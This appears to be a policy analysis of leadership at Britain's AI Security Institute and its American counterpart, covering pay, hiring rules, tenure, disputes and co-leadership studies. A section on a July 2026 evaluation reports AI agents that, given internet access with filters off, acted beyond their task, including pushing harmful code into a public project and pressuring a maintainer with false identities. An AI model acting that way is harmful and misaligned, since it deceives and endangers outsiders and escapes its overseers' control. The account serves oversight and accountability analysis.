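Neither of the two men who signed the letter did so as a scientist. In June 2026 AISI planned to have a Director and a Chief Research Officer who would both advise ministers. If the research post had been filled, its holder would most likely have signed in Burnikell's place or beside him. A well-known researcher's name might have made the letter's technical judgements harder to dismiss. AISI's web page for the letter calls the two men its "Directors", which might mean that they now share the leadership. But director is also a civil service rank, and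 Burnikell, whose published title is Chief Strategy Officer, may simply hold that rank.

It is also unclear whose idea the letter was. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the letter briefed Burnham on the growing risks and that he asked AISI to publish it. But he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the letter's date, and had also talked to AISI in the preceding days, so the letter may have put into writing what he had already heard. It was short, dated the day before a parliamentary hearing and suitable for publication the day after, so his office could well have requested it.

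#### How Burnham used it

Burnham spoke more confidently than his advisers had written. He read out the uncertainty they had expressed, but also told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could start to cause significant harm. News reports did not consistently separate his views from the institute's. The Straits Times, using a Reuters report, attributes the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" to the letter. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, attributes the same words to Burnham.

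Burnham used the advice to support a large programme. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek an agreement on human control of AI when Britain led the G20 group of large economies in 2027. AISI was to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, so its leaders were now helping to shape a diplomatic proposal as well as reporting on risks. He followed up his evidence the same day in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

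Other factors besides the letter contributed to this. Burnham told the committee that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had. He said Narayan had raised everyone's understanding of AI far above its level a few months earlier. Many ministers may therefore have learned about the institute's work from another politician. A cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had also forced benefit services offline the previous week, and Burnham said AI tools had enabled it.

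Earlier AISI research also contributed to Burnham's comments, which ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* traces to the institute's measurements of how long a cyber task AI can complete on its own. In the report Leung presented in December 2025, that length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen below five months.

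Burnham had seen newer results too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* describes a simulated company network that AISI had taken five months to design, build and secure. The first time AISI used the test, GPT-6.2 Astra, without the public version's safeguards, broke through the network in just over five hours. AISI published the result on 1 December but had shared it with Burnham before his statement that Monday, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

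Commenting on the result, De Zoete told the press that he and his colleagues had expected the tests to last much longer. A year earlier, Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, had explained its findings to reporters. Two occasions are weak evidence, but they fit a wider change in 2026, when the Director took over public and ministerial work from a technical chief.

### Kelly's route to the Commerce Secretary

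Elizabeth Kelly had a shorter formal route to the head of her department than the British Director had to his. Only Laurie Locascio, the head of NIST, stood between her and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whom Kelly called her boss. In DSIT, Ilott had a Director General and a permanent secretary between him and his minister. Kelly had also come from the White House staff, so she presumably still had contacts there.

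None of the American institute's technical chiefs had a position like Leung's. Paul Christiano and Elham Tabassi may have briefed Raimondo in person, but neither had a published reporting line to her, let alone to President Biden. If Christiano thought Kelly was understating a risk, he would have had to persuade her or appeal to her superiors, whereas Leung could have raised a similar worry about Beaumont's advice as part of her ordinary work.

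American scientists would have had a different difficulty, because Trump has dismissed the need for their main recommendation, international guardrails on AI. Better access to him would have been of limited use. Burnham, by contrast, had just made human control of AI the centre of his plans for the G20.

Both institutes moved closer to their heads of government in 2026. AISI transferred to the Cabinet Office, and the American center's staff reportedly had an informal line to the White House.

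## Pay, hiring rules and length of service

AISI called the Director and the Chief Research Officer (CRO) equal co-leaders but advertised the two posts on different terms. In June 2026 it offered the CRO £230,000 to £240,000 a year and the Director £100,000 to £162,500, so even the lowest CRO salary was about 1.4 times the highest Director salary. The institute expected the Director to stay for at least three years and the CRO for only one.

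| Term | Director | Chief Research Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | £100,000–162,500 | £230,000–240,000 |
| Employer's pension contribution on the lowest salary | £28,970 | £66,631 |
| Minimum expected stay | 3 years | 1 year |
| Working pattern | Full time | Flexible |
| Nationality | Ordinary civil service rules | Ordinary rules, or another route with special approval |
| Vetting | Security check before appointment | Whatever the role requires |

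The expected stay, which the civil service calls an "assignment duration", is not part of the contract and binds neither side. The AI Security Institute (AISI) asked candidates to confirm that they agreed to it, but a CRO could have left after six months without breaking any terms. The figures are also minimums, so a CRO might have stayed for five years. AISI did not explain the difference, but it may have thought that few leading researchers would promise to spend three years away from a field that changes every few months.

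If everyone had stayed for exactly the expected time, one Director would have worked with three CROs. By the second year the Director would have known the ministers, the staff and the intelligence agencies much better than a newly arrived CRO could. A Director who disliked a CRO's plans could also have waited for the next CRO.

The nationality rules would also have helped the Director. An American researcher with no other citizenship and no settled status in Britain could have become CRO but not Director. However, AISI tells applicants that a security check usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, and that developed vetting, a higher level of clearance, usually requires ten. A CRO who had just moved from California might therefore have started work without access to some of the secret material that the institute's tests depend on, and would have needed the Director's help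 with it.

### The CRO's pay compared with other officials' pay

The Director's pay was ordinary for the rank. The top of the range, £162,500, is the maximum for directors in the government's *Practitioner Guidance on the 2023/24 Senior Civil Service Pay Framework*. The Cabinet Office offered almost the same maximum for a director to run its work on AI, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*.

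The CRO's pay was well above the normal ranges. Even £230,000 is more than the £208,100 maximum for a Director General in the same guidance. (That maximum dates from 2023, but it had probably not risen much by June 2026, since the directors' maximum had not changed.) Early in 2026 DSIT advertised the post of Director General for AI and emerging technology at £174,000 (Dunton, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). Ilott held that post in June, and both co-leaders would probably have reported to it. On those figures the CRO would have earned at least £56,000 more than the Director General.

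The government does not cap senior salaries, but under its *Senior Pay Guidance 2023* (2023) it reviews proposals above certain thresholds and examines higher salaries more closely. AISI therefore probably had to persuade officials elsewhere in government that a scientist should be paid this much.

The CRO's pension is less certain than it appears in the table. AISI advertised a contribution of £66,631, which is 28.97% of the full £230,000, but it normally contributes 28.97% of base salary only for technical staff, whose pay also includes an allowance. If the CRO's £230,000 had been a £162,500 base and a £67,500 allowance, the contribution would have been about £47,000. DSIT's advertisements for much more junior jobs also use 28.97% of the full salary, so the advertised figure may simply come from a standard formula.

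### How AISI pays and hires its technical staff

AISI gets around civil service pay scales mainly through a "technical talent allowance", which staff receive as part of their normal monthly pay and can spend however they like. In a 2024 advertisement, AISI offered a base salary of £42,495 to £68,770 and an allowance of £42,505 to £66,230, for a total of £85,000 to £135,000, so the allowance made up about half of the pay. In another advertisement that year, it offered a base salary of £54,710 and an allowance of up to £80,290, or nearly 60% of the total.

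The allowance is worth less than the same amount of base salary because it does not count towards the pension. For someone paid £135,000 in total, of which £68,770 is base salary, the employer's pension contribution would now be about £19,900. If the whole £135,000 were base salary, it would be about £39,100.

This system created pay gaps inside the institute long before anyone advertised for a CRO. In spring 2026 AISI offered its deputy director for talent and operations at most £117,800, less than the £135,000 that some technical specialists could earn two years earlier. AISI's managers were already used to supervising, or at least working beside, people who earned more than they did.

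Hiring also needed special rules. By law, the British civil service must normally hire on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which enforces this, may allow exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them. The Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* lists AI specialists as an example of people the government struggles to recruit, alongside the large numbers it needed for Covid testing and the census.

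Speed was part of AISI's difficulty in hiring, because the people it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The institute approached the Civil Service Commission in 2024, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which let the institute make a small number of appointments within agreed limits on the type of role and selection method.

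To hire an engineer at £120,000, a salary within the range for a director, AISI would have needed the Commission's approval for her individually before appointing her under the ordinary rules for exceptions. With a class approval, it could make the offer as soon as she passed the technical and behavioural interviews, and report the appointment to the Commission later. The Commission monitored the results, expanded the pilot and has since offered the arrangement to other organisations.

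The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 appointments with a director's grade or pay that AISI made using this freedom between April and September 2025. All were temporary, for 24 months. Everyone else on the list, from several departments, was on secondment from another employer. AISI's appointees included research and software engineers, the head of alignment, the head of testing and a chief information security officer, so it did not use the exception only for scientists. The true number may be higher, because the Commission leaves out people whose names are confidential.

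A 24-month limit gives people outside the institute some influence over who stays. In a review of these exceptions, the Civil Service Commission (2024) explained that it must also approve any extension of a fixed-term appointment at this level of pay. Irving said he was leaving for family reasons. He had stayed for about 26 months, close enough to the limit that his contract might have been running out, but it is unclear on what terms AISI had hired him.

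A technical chief seems to have had a large part in these arrangements, although administration is in theory the Director's job. Leung spoke for AISI in the Commission's account, and said "we devised a process" for competing for specialists. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, an advertisement from mid-2026, describes pay and retention as "top priorities" for both the Director and the chief technology officer. The institute was still developing "non-standard reward approaches", and wanted the recruit to make senior pay and technical allowances clearer. The advertised salary was £44,620, less than a fifth of the CRO's.

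### American hiring rules

The United States has rules with similar purposes. A federal agency facing a severe shortage of candidates can get "direct-hire" authority, which lets it appoint qualified people without the usual ranking of applicants. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows universities and some nonprofits to lend staff to the government for up to two years, extendable by two more. The government can borrow an academic such as Gal this way, but not an employee of OpenAI or Google, because companies cannot lend staff under the act.

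It is unclear which of these routes, if any, NIST used for Christiano, or what it paid him. Money would have been a problem under any route. A salary of £230,000 is about $307,000 at the exchange rate used in The Indian Express, or 3% of the total funding the American institute was due to receive in 2026.

### How long the leaders have stayed

The table counts service up to the end of November 2026 and excludes British leaders' time in the taskforce that preceded the institute. Most of the figures are approximate because official announcements usually give no more than the month.

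| Institute | Person | Post | Length of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Ilott | Director | 21 to 23 months |
| UK | Beaumont | Interim director | About 11 months |
| UK | De Zoete | Director | 3 months so far |
| UK | Irving | Research director, then chief scientist | About 26 months |
| UK | Leung | Chief technology officer | 28 to 32 months |
| UK | Gal | Research director | 16 to 37 months |
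| UK | Summerfield | Research director | Up to 34 months so far |
| US | Kelly | Director | 12 months |
| US | Burns | Director | 4 days |
| US | Fall | Director | 3 months |
| US | Raman | Acting director | 4 months so far |
| US | Tabassi | Chief technology officer | Unknown |
| US | Christiano | Head of AI safety | Unknown |

In June 2026, AISI wanted a Director for three years and a CRO for only one, but the British record is nearly the reverse. No Director has yet stayed for two years, while Irving and Leung, the two former technical chiefs whose dates are best documented, both stayed for more than two. Leung divided her last 13 months between AISI and Downing Street. Two directors and two technical chiefs are far too few for a firm conclusion, and Beaumont was only supposed to be temporary.

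The directors and the technical chiefs also left for different kinds of jobs. Ilott was promoted within DSIT, and Beaumont went back to GCHQ, according to UKTN. Irving left government. A career official who steps down as director can still help the institute from another part of government, as Ilott did, while a scientist who returns to research mostly takes their knowledge elsewhere.

Leung's and Hogarth's dates are also uncertain. The AI Security Institute reported in May 2024 that it had appointed Leung since February, so the appointment could have come at any point in a period of more than three months. A minister's answer to a parliamentary question, in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), includes Hogarth's term as chair, from 10 February to 9 December 2025 at ten days a year, among appointments that had ended. AISI still listed him as chair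 the following June, so either ministers had reappointed him or the institute's web page was wrong again.

An interim director led AISI for about 11 of its first 37 months (30%). Any gap between Ilott and Beaumont lasted a few weeks at most. The American institute had a publicly named, non-acting director for only about 15 of the 34 months after Kelly's appointment. Raman has been acting director for four of the other 19 months, and it is unclear who was in charge for the rest. If Fall was also an interim appointment, as a Commerce official claimed after he resigned, the 15 months drop to 12.

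When leaders leave quickly, institutes can lose relationships as well as experience. In July 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes elected Ilott to the chair Kelly had left vacant, as THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair* reports. Within about two months he was no longer an institute director.

By the end of November, Britain's AISI had apparently been without a chief scientist for about five months and without a chief technology officer for two. The CRO's post had been advertised for almost six months. AISI may have abolished the two older posts when it created the new one, so adding these periods together would exaggerate the gap.

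### Market price or unequal partners

The simplest explanation for the CRO's salary is that people who can do the job are rare and expensive, since most of them could work for AI companies instead. AISI filled the Director's post by late August, but it had a candidate close by, as de Zoete had taken a part-time job at DSIT in March (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). The CRO's post apparently remained empty at more than twice the Director's starting salary, as one would expect if £230,000 was at or below the market rate. But the government abolished DSIT during the recruitment, which could have put off good candidates at any salary.

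Pay is not the only thing that attracts scientists to AISI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that the institute has brought top technical people into government despite paying less than the private sector. This claim relies on the Civil Service Commission's account of its own scheme, which is not a neutral source. Still, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco. If enough senior researchers would make the same choice, AISI could have offered its CRO lower pay.

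On the other hand, two people on such different salaries might not treat each other as equals. In the civil service, higher pay usually means higher rank. Staff might assume that the CRO was the real head of the institute and take their disputes to the CRO, even those about security or budgets. The Director might also resent being responsible for risk management and national security for less than half the pay. The pay gap would be harder to ignore than the existing gaps between specialists and their managers, because those specialists had not been told that they were running the institute jointly.

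But the other terms favour the Director, who would probably have stayed longer and had easier access to secret information. A high salary could have helped to balance the partnership by giving a newcomer some standing in a government that the Director already knew well. Both explanations could be right, since AISI might have had to pay the market rate and then found that the salary caused trouble between the co-leaders.

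AISI's recruitment records would be the best evidence of whether it needed to offer a CRO £240,000. If strong candidates turned that down because companies had offered them far more, the salary was not generous. If several would have accepted £160,000, AISI could have paid the CRO and the Director roughly the same. It would also help to know what the institute actually paid Irving and Leung, and whether the Directors they worked with earned less.

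The effect on equality is harder to measure, because nobody seems to have served as CRO. Exit interviews with Ilott, Beaumont, Irving and Leung could show whether pay ever influenced who gave way in a disagreement, though people leaving on good terms tend to hold back criticism. Staff might answer more frankly in surveys, and AISI could compare researchers' answers with everyone else's. The institute already requires staff to give feedback on their managers and colleagues. If it appoints a CRO, it could ask staff beforehand whom they would go to about a delayed test or an overspent budget, and ask them again a year later.

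## Reported disputes and a test that went wrong

No press report seems to describe a quarrel between a director of the British institute and one of its technical chiefs. Two public episodes come closest to showing how such leaders disagree or fail together. In March 2024, NIST staff reportedly threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI has never named the person who approved the test arrangements.

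Press reports of disputes are weak evidence, and they exaggerate conflict. Reporters have no story when a director and a chief scientist agree for two years, but they may write one if a single angry official complains. That official is usually anonymous, so readers can't judge the motive for talking.

The lack of British stories is also only weak evidence that directors and technical chiefs got on. Strict non-disclosure agreements bind AISI's staff, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, and these would make it hard for staff to talk publicly about an argument with their boss over a model. Irving wrote that friction with the rest of government had fallen during his time, which implies that there had been some, but he described none with a Director. This evidence doesn't show how well he and Ilott worked together.

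### The objections to Paul Christiano

The story about Christiano comes from VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*, published about a month before Raimondo announced his appointment. The article relies on "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation". VentureBeat did not say whether the sources worked at NIST or how many employees had threatened to resign. NIST had about 3,400 staff, so the "revolt" could have involved anything from a handful of people to a whole laboratory.

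Part of the complaint was about how Christiano was being hired. One source said that officials had rushed him through the process without anyone knowing until that day. The choice reportedly came directly from Raimondo, although VentureBeat described the post as non-political.

Staff also objected to his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that humanity's long-term future should take priority. Critics of effective altruism say its concern with a future AI catastrophe distracts from present harms such as bias and misinformation. NIST's reputation depends on neutral measurement, and employees reportedly feared these ties would compromise the new institute's objectivity.

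Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, the only named person VentureBeat quoted, partly agreed with both sides. He considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks that President Biden's executive order required. He wrote on X that people should celebrate a quick hire, because the order's deadlines made speed necessary. But he understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive, since they were used to well-grounded measurement and the government now wanted them to evaluate hypothetical risks. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it made some of the best of them leave.

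Members of the House Science Committee from both parties shared the anonymous sources' worry about scientific standards. In December 2023, they had written to NIST about a planned research partnership with RAND, a think tank with its own links to effective altruism. Their letter, which VentureBeat quoted in February 2024, complained that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential". In the same article, Rumman Chowdhury, whom the British institute had named as a research director the previous autumn, approved of putting the American institute inside NIST because NIST's employees were not political appointees. If a cabinet secretary had personally picked an outside scientist, that was close to the opposite of what Chowdhury had praised.

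VentureBeat asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment but printed no reply, so there is no denial to weigh against the claims. A later article from April, reproduced in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, calls the original report "controversial" and refers to "rumors" of opposition among the staff. It attributes that opposition to Christiano's "AI doomer" views, since he is known for putting the chance of AI development ending in doom at 50%. This objection differs slightly from the one VentureBeat reported, but it comes from the same two anonymous sources, so the second article doesn't confirm the first.

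Christiano got the job. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* quotes NIST Director Laurie Locascio as saying that Christiano and the other new leaders would "help establish the measurement science" needed for safe AI. Her statement would have suited an audience of worried scientists, but a NIST director would say the same about almost any appointment. No resignation in protest seems to have become public. The threats may have been exaggerated, or people may have meant them but stayed.

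If the report was accurate, this was a dispute between an agency's scientists and the politician who had chosen an outsider. Both the objectors and Christiano were technical people. VentureBeat mentions Kelly, the policy leader, only as someone it tried to reach, and doesn't mention Tabassi, the technical chief who came from NIST. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how directors and technical chiefs get on.

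It could still have affected them. Christiano's small team needed help from NIST's laboratories, and some staff there may have resented him before he arrived. Kelly would have had to defend an appointment that her boss had reportedly made, while Tabassi was probably better placed to persuade her former colleagues to accept him. It is not publicly known whether either of them had to.

### The evaluation of July 2026

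The evidence about the failed test is much better, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own account. *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which AI agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated computer network. Researchers ran the challenge 122 times with seven models to compare an existing network with a new one.

They gave the agents access to the open internet to let them download tools and to match what a skilled human attacker could do. They also switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the task across ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused the code.

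Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but by then some of the activity had lasted up to three days.

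### Who approved the arrangements

The AI Security Institute did not name anybody. It came closest when it wrote about internet access that, for earlier models, the risk "was judged to be acceptable", but "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Readers can't tell who made the original judgement, and "we" could mean the team that ran the test, the research directors, the interim director or all of them.

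Perhaps nobody approved the arrangements for this particular test. Open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber evaluations, while its other evaluations already had tighter network controls. AISI has since decided that staff must justify internet access each time, which suggests that the cyber team didn't previously need to ask. If so, the important decision was made earlier, when somebody gave cyber tests open access, and the mistake in July was that nobody reconsidered it.

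The leaders had an obvious reason to reconsider it that month. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during one of OpenAI's own tests. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in *Control. Ownership. Perspective* that AISI ran its test the following week. He suspects that AISI's main regret is not having changed its methods immediately, which would have prevented the incident.

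A week is not long, and AISI's leadership was unusually short-staffed. Beaumont was interim director, and the institute had been advertising the job since June. Irving had left, and there was no Chief Research Officer. Leung was still chief technology officer but was also advising a new Prime Minister. On 22 July, three days before the first unsanctioned actions, the government published the details of AISI's move to another department. This may not have affected a routine cyber test, but reviewing old permissions is easy to postpone, especially when the people who would do it are leaving or have a second job.

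Burnikell led the evaluation teams before his promotion in August, but someone at that level would not normally check the network settings of each test. No published source connects him with this test.

### Why the failure falls between two jobs

AISI advertised in June for two equal co-leaders, but neither had started by the end of July. The job descriptions therefore can't show who was responsible for the incident. They also don't make clear who would have been responsible if it had happened under the planned arrangement.

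The AI Security Institute (AISI) had made the Director responsible for security, ethics and assurance, and the CRO responsible for technical strategy. The incident involved both areas of responsibility. The table lists the problems and test conditions that AISI described, with a reason for assigning each one to the Director and a reason for assigning it to the CRO.

| Feature of the test | Reason to hold the Director responsible | Reason to hold the CRO responsible |
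|---|---|---|
| Agents had open internet access | It put people outside the institute at risk | Researchers wanted a realistic test |
| Developers' filters were off | Misusing this privilege could damage relations with the companies | Filters hide what a model can do |
| Nobody watched the runs live | Monitoring is a security arrangement | Only people who understand a test can tell which actions are out of bounds |
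| Some task descriptions wrongly led agents to believe there was no permitted solution | Assurance includes catching errors | The descriptions were part of the experiment |
| Agents had no specific instruction to leave real people alone | Involving members of the public is an ethical matter | Extra instructions can change what a test measures |

The faulty task descriptions seem to be mostly the CRO's responsibility, and the lack of live monitoring mostly the Director's. Either of them could be responsible for the other problems.

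The outdated judgement about risk would have been the hardest failure to prevent. A CRO would have known how much more capable the latest models were, since measuring this is the institute's main work. A Director would have been responsible for deciding whether the old safety arrangements were still good enough, and somebody had to connect that decision to what the CRO knew. Open internet access might have looked like an arrangement that had worked for years to a Director without a technical background, and like a normal part of a cyber test to a CRO. Each could reasonably have assumed that the other was content with it.

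The co-leaders would also have been jointly responsible for delivery and reputation, but neither had a specific duty to check beforehand. Their joint responsibility would have helped mainly after the event, when both would have had to apologise.

AISI could solve much of this with a simple rule requiring the CRO to tell the Director whenever a new model passed a certain level of ability. Existing permissions would then lapse until the Director renewed them. The new requirement to justify internet access is a step towards this, but AISI did not say who must accept the justification. The decision remains a technical one if a research director can accept it, but if the security team must do so, the Director gets something close to a veto over experiments, a power the June descriptions left unclear.

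Blaming the failure on divided leadership would be a mistake, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which each have one chief executive, disclosed similar problems with their own tests that summer. Martin thinks AISI can hardly be blamed for testing the companies' models the same way the companies did. A single head might well have missed the danger too, though it would have been clearer afterwards whose job it was to notice it.

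### Who answered for it and what changed

AISI took responsibility as an organisation. Its report has no named author and no statement from a leader. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, quoted the institute but did not quote any individual who works there.

The officials who commented under their own names worked elsewhere in government. Martin quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, who called for real-time oversight of such technologies and warned against relying on "detection alone after the fact", which is more or less what AISI had done. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended Britain's voluntary testing system but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

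Martin focuses on the agents' owner, while headlines such as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* focus on the agents. He compares AISI to a military commander, who is as responsible for a disaster if he sends robots into a building as if he bombs it, and he praises the institute for accepting that the agent was its own. But a commander is a particular person whose identity soldiers know, and Martin applies the principle to AISI as a whole without asking which of its leaders was in command.

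Beaumont would have been well suited to face questions, since his official biography, *Interim Director*, mentions leadership experience during major terrorist incidents. UKTN reported on 21 August, less than four weeks after the incident, that he was returning to GCHQ. AISI had already advertised for a permanent Director in June, and it publicly thanked him for guiding it through "rapid growth", which suggests that he did not lose his job over the test. His successor, de Zoete, took over the promised reforms but had not been in charge when the test went wrong.

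Parliament does not seem to have pressed either man about it publicly. Byrne's September letter to de Zoete was only about the delayed meeting, which Byrne's committee wanted for an inquiry into AI and the workforce.

AISI promised monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, finer control over internet access, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. It also began to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. Martin took this as a commitment never to run another test without live monitoring and a way to stop the agent, but the institute wrote only that it was "introducing" such monitoring. It did not give a date, name the person in charge or promise to suspend tests in the meantime.

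### The leaders' independence

The incident also revived suspicions about AISI's closeness to the companies it tests. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a theory that leading developers, and safety advocates associated with AISI, were determined to prove that AI could go rogue. Their supposed aims included regulations that would hold back open-source competitors. The passage appears under the heading "Poor security, not a conspiracy". The law firm Pinsent Masons mentions a related suspicion that the incidents were stunts to show off the developers' new tools.

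AISI does not appear to have answered these claims directly. The nearest thing to a reply is its incident report. An institute that wanted to frighten people would have had little reason to publicise its faulty task descriptions, or to write that its design choices had partly "enabled the behaviour". AISI did call the behaviour new and potentially deceptive, but also asked readers to interpret the incident with caution.

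The suspicion is relevant to the technical chiefs because several used to work for these companies. Irving and Mudigonda came from Google DeepMind, and Leung from OpenAI. This experience is much of what qualifies them to examine a frontier model, but it also means they may be testing the work of friends or future employers. The White House considered a career at Anthropic reason enough to remove Collin Burns as director of the American institute. AISI has hired people with similar careers since it was founded, and no published evidence shows that any of them softened a result.

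A Director is more likely to face questions about politics. Trendall reported in March 2026 that De Zoete had been digital director of Vote Leave, the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, and had worked closely there with Dominic Cummings. Criticism of AISI's independence has mostly concerned companies rather than political parties, though his background could have made him a controversial choice to lead a scientific body.

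The Director's job includes both securing companies' cooperation and protecting the institute's independence from them, and these duties can conflict. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who consider AISI highly effective, argue that its way of working is under threat because it depends on the goodwill of frontier developers. After the July incident, for example, AISI told the public in early August that Anthropic's model was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. Less than a month later, Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute before releasing it. Nothing published connects the two events, and pressure from Washington is at least as plausible a reason. But any Director would have to consider whether publishing another embarrassing result might lead to the institute losing access to a model.

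Mint argues in the institute's defence that it has no commercial conflicts of interest and is far from Silicon Valley. The first claim is mostly right, since AISI sells nothing, although some of the companies have contributed to its alignment grants. They are also helping it investigate the July incident. Anthropic and OpenAI know their models better than anyone else, but they would benefit if most of the blame fell on AISI's test setup.

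The Indian Express quoted Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute, as saying that "companies can’t be left to mark their own homework". But in August 2026 AISI was assessing its own conduct. It said it intended to work with the nonprofit METR on an independent review, but the two had not yet agreed on its scope. A review limited to what the agents did would not establish who had let them onto the internet.

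## What studies of paired leaders in other organisations found

Hospitals, theatres and some large companies have had paired leaders for decades, and researchers have studied far more of these pairs than the AI institutes have ever had. Most pairs in the case studies learned to work together, but few gave both leaders' expertise equal weight. Nobody has convincingly shown that an organisation gets better results from two leaders than from one.

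The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued for two leaders in 1965. According to *Clarifying Nurse–Physician Dual Leadership in Acute Hospital Settings*, he thought leaders of complex organisations face both technical and social demands, and that one person cannot meet both effectively.

Researchers have tested such ideas with case studies, which use interviews and observation to show how pairs divide their work. They have also used statistical studies to compare results across many organisations, but these usually contain very little information about the leaders' daily work.

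### How pairs share the work

Gibeau, Langley and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Competing Demands through Co-leadership?*, followed 20 pairs of leaders in four Quebec health organisations for two years. Each pair was a doctor and an administrator who jointly ran a clinical programme. The researchers interviewed the leaders, watched their meetings and read their role descriptions. They then sorted the leaders' arguments into those based on professional expertise, on budgets and hierarchy, or on the needs of patients, and used this to identify six types of pair.

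| Type | Pairs | How the two worked |
|---|---|---|
| Dyad of one | 2 | The administrator did nearly everything, and the doctor tried to get involved but failed |
| Professional consulting | 6 | The administrator did most of the work, and the doctor gave advice when asked |
| Boundary duo | 2 | They had similar influence, divided the work by expertise and took the biggest decisions together |
| Management duo | 4 | They had separate tasks, but both thought mainly like managers |
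| Management unit | 4 | They were almost interchangeable, and both thought like managers |
| Mission unit | 2 | They were almost interchangeable, and both thought mainly about patients |

The administrator dominated eight of the 20 pairs. One doctor in these pairs called her role "pure fiction". In another eight, the two cooperated well, but the doctor had largely adopted the administrator's way of thinking. One of these doctors wanted his health centre to perform best on finance and staffing as well as care. Gibeau and colleagues concluded that a pair that gets on smoothly may not be doing its job, because one leader may have adopted the other's way of thinking.

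This matters for AISI, where no quarrel between a director and a technical chief has become public. Outsiders can't tell from that whether Ilott and Irving balanced science and government well or whether one of them usually deferred to the other.

The boundary duos came closest to the ideal, and each had one person who understood both sides. In Quebec that person was the doctor, who had learned to think like a manager; administrators rarely did the reverse. At AISI that person could be Burnikell, a civil servant who has led technical teams.

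The study offers limited evidence about whether pairs work, because Gibeau and colleagues did not measure the quality of care or the programmes' finances and so couldn't say which type of pair was best for patients. They also judged the balance between the leaders mostly from interviews, and a doctor who talks about budgets may only have learned how to persuade managers. Most of the administrators had run their programmes alone before the doctors arrived, which gave them a large head start. Gibeau and colleagues expected results to be less one-sided elsewhere, or even reversed in the arts, where artistic directors often have a lot of power.

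Reid and Karambayya studied paired leaders in arts organisations, where an artistic director works beside an administrative director who manages the money. According to Gibeau and colleagues, they concentrated on conflict and trust and did not closely examine how each leader's beliefs affected the collaboration. They also introduced the idea of a "shadow of history", meaning that past events in an organisation can affect how two leaders get on now. This might well apply to a new AISI director paired with a scientist who had already outlasted two directors.

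Conflict between paired leaders also affects the employees directly below them. Inside the Arts' *Shared Leadership Provides Opportunity To Manage Up* (2017) describes a study of these employees, who can be torn between artistic and financial demands and unsure whom to obey. At AISI, a research manager could be in this position if the technical chief wanted another month of tests and the director wanted the computers for something else.

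#### Six Swedish pairs who were formally equal

The closest match to AISI's plan of June 2026 comes from Sweden, where Döös, Sturesson Stabel and von Knorring (2025, *The co-leadership dance*) studied the leaders of six urgent care units. Each unit had a manager, usually a nurse, responsible for staff and money, and a doctor responsible for medical questions and patient safety. The two were equals and reported to the same department manager. The researchers interviewed all 12 leaders in April 2022, when most had been in these posts for just over a year, and 11 of them again 14 or 15 months later.

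Despite the official division of work, the pairs kept renegotiating who did what, often over coffee, and came to share more of the work. In a training exercise, they sorted their tasks into individual and joint ones and realised that many needed both of them even when only one was formally responsible. One manager said that most of their work had turned out to be in the grey zone between the two jobs.

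Overlap between the two leaders' roles was a problem mainly when one stepped into the other's area without asking. This caused frustration and left staff unsure who was responsible. Asking the other leader for an opinion on a difficult case usually strengthened the partnership. The pairs also tried to agree before they spoke to staff, so that nobody could play one of them off against the other.

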